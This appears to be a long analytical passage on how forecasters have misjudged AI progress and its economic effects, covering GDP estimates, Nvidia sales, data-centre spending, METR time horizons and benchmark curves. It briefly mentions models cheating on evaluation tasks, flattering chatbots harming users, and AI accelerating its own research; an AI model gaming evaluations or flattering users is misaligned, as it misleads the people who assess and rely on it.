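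The economists' forecasts differed from official projections. Of nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office was higher, at 2.8%. The gap is wider for the share of adults working or looking for work, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to be 62.1% in the late 2040s, nearly four points more than the economists do. But most of that gap has little to do with AI, since the economists expected only 59.2% even if AI progress was slow.

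Participation is also a different measure from unemployment. People who lose their jobs and keep looking for new ones still count as part of the labour force, so unemployment could reach the 10–20% that Dario Amodei warned of without any fall in participation. The economists did forecast less unemployment than he warned of, with a median of only about 6% even in the rapid scenario.

### What AI has added to output so far

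In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he estimates that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

Imports explain most of the difference. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $100 server from abroad, statisticians add $100 for investment and subtract $100 for imports. Furman assumes imports make up 75% of the extra spending, but says the true share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller. The rise in share prices that came with the boom has also led people to spend more. With that spending included, the boom's estimated effect doubles to about 0.6% of GDP, and it lowers unemployment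 by about 0.3 percentage points. These are total effects since the boom began in mid-2024, not annual additions to growth.

Most of this is weak evidence of whether AI is useful. Builders and electricians earn the same wages whether or not anyone ends up using the data centre. Furman left out productivity gains, which he believes are starting to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI had small effects on employment and productivity. They suggested that the recent rise in productivity growth had causes that predate generative AI. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that excludes gains from working existing staff and machines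 harder. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

So economists who expected modest effects have been right so far. That doesn't count for much yet, because small effects in 2026 are consistent with both a delayed transformation of the economy and none at all. Even *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research institute belonging to Anthropic, includes a scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Its other two scenarios involve much bigger changes.

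### Nvidia's sales

Financial analysts have had many more of their forecasts tested. Nvidia designs the chips that do most of the world's AI computing, and it reports its sales every quarter. In May 2023, analysts expected sales of $6.52 billion for the quarter that had just ended, and the company reported $7.19 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Their forecast for the next quarter was much worse. They expected $7.15 billion, while Nvidia forecast about $11 billion. It sold about $13.5 billion, nearly twice the analysts' figure.

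By 2026 the errors were smaller in percentage terms. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, reports that sales for the quarter ending in July were 4.2% above the consensus. For the following quarter, analysts expected $105.4 billion before Nvidia gave its guidance, and Nvidia eventually reported $115.8 billion. The result was about 10% above the forecast, compared with 89% in the comparable case from 2023, though the later miss was larger in dollars.

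Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales now stay very close to the company's own guidance. REX Shares' *NVIDIA Earnings* (2026) compares sales with that guidance over 14 quarters. REX has an interest in the subject because it sells funds that bet on Nvidia's shares, but the comparison uses Nvidia's published figures. Sales beat the guidance every time, by 22.8% at the peak in 2023 and by 2.5% to 5.7% in the latest six quarters. Just before the November 2026 results, 45 analysts expected sales only 0.7% above the guidance of $108 billion. Sales were 7.2% above it, the widest margin in two years.

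An analyst could have beaten the consensus by adding 4.5%, the average margin over guidance in the previous six quarters, to the company's guidance. That gives a forecast of about $112.9 billion, which would have been 2.6% too low, compared with 6.5% for the consensus. This looks like a bias that analysts could have corrected, although some may have seen no reason to do so. A company that likes to beat forecasts has a reason to set cautious guidance, and analysts may accept it to stay on good terms with its managers.

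Longer-range forecasts can still be far off. In August 2026, analysts expected Nvidia's sales to grow by 44% in its 2028 fiscal year, and the company then forecast growth of about 70%. If Nvidia is right, sales that year will be about 18% higher than the analysts' growth rate implied.

After underestimating Nvidia, analysts also underestimated memory-chip makers. Otto (2026) notes in *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* that upward revisions to forecasts for Nvidia became smaller and slower in early 2026, while those for memory-chip makers began to resemble the revisions for Nvidia in 2023. Between March and August, analysts raised their forecast of Micron's fiscal 2027 sales of DRAM, its main type of memory chip, by 50%. They had already known for years that AI companies were buying enormous numbers of processors, which need memory.

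### Spending on data centres

The companies that run the largest cloud data centres, known as hyperscalers, are among Nvidia's biggest customers. Analysts have underestimated their capital spending too, and here the errors have grown. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected spending to rise by about 20% over the year. It rose by more than 50% both times. In December 2025 the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion. Yearly totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* allow a rough comparison:

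| Year | Growth analysts expected | Growth in spending | Spending compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | 56% | About 30% higher |
| 2025 | About 20% | 73% | About 44% higher |
| 2026 | About 27% | About 87% | About 47% higher |

The 2026 result is still partly an estimate, and the two sources may not cover the same companies. But a comparison using only reported spending supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, Morningstar (2025) reported a consensus forecast of $402 billion in 2026 spending for four of the companies. By REX's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent about $500 billion by the end of September 2026.

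Knowing about the bias didn't remove it. In December 2025, Goldman pointed out that the consensus forecast had been too low two years running, and said that 2026 spending could exceed it by as much as $200 billion. Six weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported the bank's own forecast as $539 billion, barely above the consensus. By August, analysts expected about $800 billion, more than the upper figure Goldman had given in December.

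The August figure, from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), leaves out private companies and most of the world outside the United States, so it understates total AI investment.

Analysts have raised their longer-range forecasts even more. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) reports that they have raised their initial estimates of five companies' fiscal 2027 spending by an average of 183%. The average revision over the previous decade was 33%, so analysts' estimates were also too low before the boom, but by much less.

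In the consensus forecast that Vanguard charts, spending is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays almost flat until 2030. This resembles the International Energy Agency's flat solar projections. But spending has to level off at some point. If it grew by 50% a year from 2027, it would reach about $3.7 trillion in 2030, or roughly 11% of today's American GDP.

The errors on Nvidia and on data centres are also largely the same error, because much of what the hyperscalers spend becomes Nvidia's sales. Managers decide how much to spend, and they have been surprised as well. In July 2026 Alphabet raised the upper limit of its own spending plan for the year from $190 billion to $205 billion. An analyst who underestimates a company's budget hasn't necessarily underestimated what the money will earn.

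### Companies that AI threatens

The nearest modern equivalent of Kodak is a software company whose customers might use an AI agent instead of its product. Investors reacted to this threat much sooner than they did to digital cameras. Goldman noted in December 2025 that software and services shares had struggled for months, and Otto calls the weakness of ServiceNow, Salesforce and Adobe one of the most dramatic market moves of the AI boom. By contrast, Benner's 2008 study found that for several years digital photography and internet telephony seemed to have little influence on the share prices of established film and telephone companies.

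We can't tell from falling share prices what the analysts thought. They may have warned investors early or kept recommending the shares as prices fell. To repeat Benner's later study of analysts' reports, researchers would have to check how often reports on software companies discussed AI agents, whether analysts cut their forecasts for later years, and whether they justified "buy" ratings by the strength of the old business. Goldman attributed the weak shares to the companies not yet earning more from AI, which is different from expecting AI to destroy the revenue they already have.

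Investors may also have marked these companies down too far. A software company already has its customers' data and trust, and it can sell its own agents, much as GE sold its own CAT scanners. It will take several years of earnings to find out whether the markdown was too large.

Alphabet's experience looks more like Verizon's. Its search engine competes with AI chatbots, and it is spending heavily to respond. Its shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plan in July 2026. Otto reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, which worried investors. Telephone analysts used the same measure to argue against fibre. One analyst quoted by Barron's complained that investors were being asked to "underwrite a spending program before its return is visible".

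However, analysts have also raised their forecasts of Google Cloud's 2026 revenue by $20 billion. They are counting the benefits of the spending as well as its cost, which the telephone analysts were slow to do. The benefits are easier to count in cloud computing because customers start paying soon after a data centre opens. If the main benefit of Alphabet's investment were to stop people from leaving its search engine in 2032, that benefit would be much harder to see in a quarterly report.

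### Programmers who slowed down

Economists have also expected too much of AI. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Economists predicted that the tools would cut task time by 39%, and AI experts predicted 38%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

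The programmers made the same mistake. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they thought it had saved 20%. Surveys in which workers estimate their own gains from AI may therefore be unreliable. But the trial was small, the programmers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools date from early 2025.

In February 2026, METR reported different results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no speed-up. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The economists' forecast of a 39% speed-up was far off for the tools in the first trial, but its direction may have been wrong for only a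 short time.

### Why the errors can point in opposite directions

Forecasters can underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate what it adds to the economy, because the economic effect also depends on how much companies use AI and how much it saves them. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to help with 20% of all work, companies to use it for half of that work, and the savings to be 30% wherever they use it. The total saving is 20% × 50% × 30%, or 3% of all work. Now suppose AI turns out to be able to help with 40% of work, but companies use it for only 15% of that, with the same 30% savings. The total saving is 1.8%, which is less than the forecast even though AI can help with twice as much work as the forecaster expected.

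METR's first trial shows that the savings can even be negative for a while. Carollo and colleagues found that most companies hardly use AI, which suggests that low adoption is also holding down the total.

Revenue can differ from both. If a company cancels a $100 software subscription and pays $100 for an AI service that does the same job, AI revenue rises by $100 but the company produces no more than before. Conversely, people may get a lot of use from a free chatbot that brings in no revenue. Nvidia's customers have to buy chips before they can sell any AI services, so Nvidia's sales can double while productivity hardly changes.

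An analyst who was too pessimistic about Nvidia may have had the same view of AI as an economist who was right to expect little extra growth. The boom in data centres proved the analyst wrong within months, but it can't show whether the economist will still be right in 2030.

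## Which analyst errors carry over to AI forecasts

Kodak's analysts underestimated digital photography, and most AI forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores and time horizons, but possibly for different reasons. An analyst's error carries over only if AI forecasters face the conditions that produced it. If it does carry over, there should be recognisable signs of it in their forecasts.

| Analysts' error | What produced it | Do AI forecasters face this? | As an explanation of AI forecasts |
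|---|---|---|---|
| Category anchoring | Analysts compared each company with others in its industry | Partly, since they choose their own comparisons | Possible |
| Inattention | Analysts had no reason to discuss products without earnings | Rarely, since surveys ask about AI directly | Weak |
| Outdated measures | Valuation formulas suited the old business | Yes, because AI systems outgrow tests quickly | Likely |
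| Cost of analysing the unusual | Extra work brought the bank no extra income | Yes, because testing AI systems is expensive | Possible |
| Incentives | Fees, careers and access to managers | Company heads and financial analysts do, but most panelists don't | Weak |

### Category anchoring

Brokerages assigned a category to analysts who covered Kodak from the first day. AI forecasters have to choose what to compare AI with, and they disagree. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) presented the choice as between an "alien mind" and something closer to earlier revolutionary technologies. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* proposes a third category.

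In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for comparing AI with earlier technologies. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades because inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products all take time.

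This looks like category anchoring, because it groups AI with electricity and predicts that AI will spread at a similar speed. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. They say their claim is about causes: AI affects society only when people deploy it, and a better model can't by itself remove obstacles such as slow-moving institutions.

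Comparing AI with electricity isn't a mistake in itself. Anchoring also involves adjusting too little when new evidence arrives, so it matters what evidence would change a forecaster's mind. Forecasters who expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve rapidly wouldn't change their minds after a breakthrough in those abilities. Their view is consistent, but it means that surprises like the 2026 results in mathematics can't correct an economic forecast based on it.

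Narayanan and Kapoor made one testable prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities also depend on their tools and training, and that a good team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy the data allow. By July 2026 the best AI systems had matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, though Good Judgment disputes the comparison. A tie is consistent with the prediction, which a clear and lasting AI lead would refute.

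The two camps also disagree about how fast AI is spreading. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but pointed out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The two camps emphasize different measures, users and working hours, much as Blodget looked at Amazon's revenue and Cohen at its losses.

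Many members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved AI to a higher category as evidence came in, rather than staying stuck in their first one. The share of its experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, a class that includes electricity, rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice moved up from "technology of the decade", which includes credit cards, to "technology of the century". Experts on average also gave a 24% chance to the class that includes agriculture and 11% to the highest class, which includes the rise of humans.

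Nobody can know before 2040 whether the panelists revised their forecasts enough, but the direction of their revisions is some evidence. People who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise a forecast next, because they would already have made the change. People who adjust too little keep revising in the same direction. On the importance scale, 15% of panelists moved up by more than one point and 11% moved down, which is nearly balanced.

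*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts of human-level AI from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. But many of these revisions followed the same run of surprisingly good language models, so they can't each be counted as an independent test.

Category anchoring may therefore cause forecasters to predict that AI will change the economy slowly. It doesn't explain the missed benchmark forecasts well, because someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology can still expect its scores to rise quickly.

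People can also anchor on science fiction. Someone who first hears of AI as superintelligence may treat each new system as a step towards an all-powerful machine. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such language distorts people's understanding of AI and misdirects their concern. The article followed a United Nations speech in which President Trump argued for calling AI "super intelligence".

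This anchor should lead to forecasts that run ahead of events and are revised down too slowly. *AI 2027* did predict faster progress than most measures showed in 2025, but later revisions have moved its dates in both directions. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay that tried to describe the world of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. So this anchor may distort forecasts of AI's social effects more than forecasts of its capabilities.

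### Inattention

Kodak's analysts could leave the DCS 100 out of their reports because nobody required them to discuss it. Survey panelists, however, have to think about FrontierMath because they are asked for a number. They may still rely on old information, and some surveys have supplied it, including outdated figures for OpenAI's revenue and for AI's share of work.

Inattention is more likely to affect which questions forecasters ask. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users, took most observers by surprise. Meanwhile, the election manipulation that many had predicted didn't materialise. Scoring forecasts can't reveal this kind of oversight, because a question nobody asked has no forecasts to score.

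Inattention is a weak explanation for wrong answers. It might better explain errors in official growth projections, which can leave AI out. A researcher could apply Benner's method to these projections by counting how often they discuss AI.

### Outdated measures

Telephone analysts kept counting copper lines after companies had started moving customers to fibre. AI forecasters have a similar problem with benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means the best systems' scores are too close to the maximum to show which system is better.

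The time horizon has no maximum, but METR's tasks are limited in length. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Results had become very imprecise even before that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

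A saturated test can't measure further progress, but tests can also overstate AI's abilities, because they favour work that a computer can mark. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by the models useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

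The error of relying on a flawed measure is likely to carry over to AI forecasts. Forecasters know the flaws, since METR lists them beside its results, but they keep using its time horizon for lack of anything better. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls the time horizon the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. But this error doesn't explain why forecasts were too low rather than too high, because a flawed AI test can err in either direction, whereas counting copper lines always made a move to fibre look bad.

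### The cost of analysing the unusual

Brokerages earned nothing extra for the work of understanding Monsanto. Testing AI systems is also laborious. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model. It runs every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and then people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR can't test every model, and one version of its results page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those it hadn't measured.

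Forecasters depend on very few sources. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects 71 quantitative results about AI progress, and 52 of them (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa chose which systems to include, so the share could differ in a fuller collection. But if METR's method has a fault, all 52 results may share it.

Some evidence is unavailable to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

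A company's share price supposedly suffers when the company costs too much to analyze. AI forecasts have no share price, so the same problem would show up as late measurements and forecasts that lag behind the best systems. The time-horizon survey may be an example. While it was open, METR published a result twice as high as the survey's starting figure, for a model that may well have existed when the survey began. The cost of analysis may cause low forecasts, but one example isn't much evidence.

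### Incentives

The incentives behind earlier forecasts carry over to AI forecasts. The heads of AI companies sell the technology they forecast, and they have mostly been too optimistic. Financial analysts still need access to managers, and their forecasts of Nvidia's sales stay close to the company's guidance.

Incentives don't explain why survey panels guessed too low. Superforecasters' reputations depend on accuracy, yet in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. If employers' interests determined researchers' forecasts, colleagues should agree, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

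Some researchers may lower their forecasts to avoid looking gullible. Todd recalls that many people accused him of falling for AI executives' hype in his March 2025 article. If such criticism lowers forecasts much, anonymous or private forecasts should be higher than signed or public ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that some company researchers they respect predict, both publicly and privately, that AI research will soon be automated. This is only the impression of people who also expect rapid progress, but it doesn't suggest a large gap between private and public forecasts.

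### A new trend, unclear questions and changing tests

Forecasters can also guess too low without making any of these errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, but Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Suppose the time horizon is now one hour. In 14 months it will be four hours if it doubles every seven months, and about 11 hours if it doubles every four. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold might sensibly predict seven hours. That will be nearly 40% too low if the fast trend lasts and 75% too high if the slow one returns.

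Because the fast trend lasted, sensible hedging looked like bias. This probably explains much of the error in forecasts from early 2025. It is a weaker excuse for forecasts made in 2026, when the faster pace had already lasted about two years.

Unclear questions are a less important source of error in AI forecasts. They matter for forecasts of human-level AI because people define it differently, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that substantial disagreement remains even when people share a definition and the same information. They matter little for forecasts of FrontierMath scores, which leave little room for interpretation.

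Changes in the tests are a better explanation. METR has replaced its original tasks with a larger set, and Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new ones, even with the same models. With only seven models, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.02 to 1.39.

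This could also help explain a revision in April 2026, when Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). They cited METR's new version as one reason, along with new models that had stayed on the fast trend. Dividing 5.5 by 1.2 gives about 4.6, so the new version alone could account for most of the revision.

The statistical model behind the time horizon adds more uncertainty. METR (2026) suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

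### Linear thinking about curved scores

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate this in his early forecasts.

Odds are easier to extrapolate than scores. A model that solves 10% of the problems solves one for every nine it fails, so its odds are 1 to 9. The same improvement in odds can mean very different gains in score:

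| Score before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 2 to 49 | About 4% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | About 18% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | About 67% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | About 95% |

Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because every doubling of the odds adds the same amount. On that scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 18%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would see the gain from 2% to 4% and expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%.

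The expert panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look like linear thinking. Before GPT-5.2, the best score was about 7%. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, a gain of 7 points in the first year and then about 5 points a year. If the odds of solving a problem kept growing at the rate implied by the 2026 forecast, the score would reach about 80% by the end of 2030. Linear thinking would produce a nearly straight line like the experts' forecast, though they may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

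Thinking in odds doesn't make every forecast accurate, as FrontierMath shows. The best score on this benchmark rose from 2% to about 40% in roughly a year, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 33. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another nine months, the score would reach about 90%, while a straight line gives about 69%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

But by the end of 2024 OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3. Someone who measured the year's progress from that score would have forecast only 51% with a straight line and 53% with odds. The starting point affected the forecast much more than the scale did.

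### From 1.5 hours to 3.4

The panel's time-horizon forecast avoids some of these complications, because the time horizon has no upper limit and the survey opened well after the trend had changed. On 20 April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months.

Seven months is also the doubling time that METR originally found for the period since 2019, according to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. Faster trends would have given much higher forecasts:

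| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 3.4 hours |
| 5.5 months | Kokotajlo and colleagues' earlier estimate | 4.3 hours |
| 4.5 months | Lifland's estimate in April 2026 | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | 6.4 hours |

Kokotajlo and colleagues had published the two lower estimates on 2 April, before the survey opened. Todd forecast about 6 hours.

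Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, has described relying on the older trend. In January 2026 the best 50% horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative.

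The panel may also have relied on the old trend, but its other answers cast doubt on this. At the old pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, whereas the median expert expected that in 2030. The public, who probably know little about METR's trends, gave a year-end forecast of 3 hours, close to the experts'. Perhaps many people just roughly doubled the starting figure.

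The faster trends didn't predict METR's May result either. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon would not have passed 3 hours 6 minutes until late August. The panel's forecast was low partly because one model did unusually well, and individual models can land well above any trend.

METR's later estimate makes the forecast look even worse. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. The comparison is reasonable because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, but the new estimate uses harder tasks and was not available in April.

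### Steep or discontinuous

AI progress can look like a series of jumps because individual benchmarks rise so quickly once models begin to solve them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

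Under the formula, a model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The odds of solving a problem are e^(α(C − D)), so steady growth in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor each year. A score can rise from 10% to 90%, which takes a little over six doublings of the odds, without any jump in capability.

On this scale, the best models improved in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method does not use models' release dates, so it does not force the line to be straight. Ho and colleagues calculate that this steady pace corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon every four to five months.

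Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse on one that involved images. Their data end in 2025, and progress may have sped up since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

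Even doubling the pace of AI progress would steepen the trend without producing a jump. After a year at twice the old pace, AI would be one year ahead of its old trend, whereas AI Impacts looked for jumps of at least ten years. METR's May result was only about seven months ahead of the original time-horizon trend.

Neither side in the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology claims that a discontinuity has already happened. The AI Futures Project writes that its model contains no discontinuities, only curves that grow very fast, and compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps because AI begins to improve itself.

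METR's findings make it more plausible that AI will accelerate its own progress to superintelligence, but they don't show that it will. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress even if AI did all the thinking, because testing ideas requires computing power.

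### Ways to correct the forecasts

Forecasters should start from the recent trend and explain any departure from it. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts that assumed current trends would continue did better than the median forecast of all participants. In Mullins's results, forecasts based on numerical trends also did better than expert opinion, though nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one report.

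The choice of curve can still ruin the forecast. In a paper dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. On such a curve, the slowdown begins halfway to the ceiling. GPT-5, which came out that August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling was probably below five hours. Later in February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the confidence interval was above five. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, but their curve was at least as fragile.

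Pooling forecasts also helps, as it did in the 2022 tournament, but only if the forecasters make different mistakes. It would have improved the time-horizon forecast very little, because experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends bringing in people from other fields, such as econometricians and historians of technology. They would improve a pooled forecast only if they didn't all start from the same trend.

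Forecasters can also decide in advance which results would change their minds. The telephone analysts changed their measures only after the old ones had started giving poor results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests setting triggers, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own. The evidence for using triggers comes from past failures rather than from trials comparing forecasters with and without them.

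A forecast should also name the version of the test. METR introduced new tasks in November, between the panel's forecast and its deadline, so the year-end result may depend on which version is used. To compare two versions, researchers need to run the same models on both. Costa estimates that they would need roughly 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% difference in how fast scores rise.

Forecasters who have guessed too low may overcorrect. They can check for this by testing the correction on forecasts other than the ones that prompted it. Someone who responded to underestimating AI progress by expecting faster progress in every technology would have made even worse forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture, where experts had already expected too much. Todd reports that his AI forecasts improved after he allowed for the faster trend and the shape of benchmark scores, though his revenue forecast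 may have been too high.

Cotra may have overcorrected. After calling the 24-hour forecast much too conservative, Cotra guessed that the 50% horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. The new tasks are harder, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but the 24-hour forecast was much closer to the new estimate.
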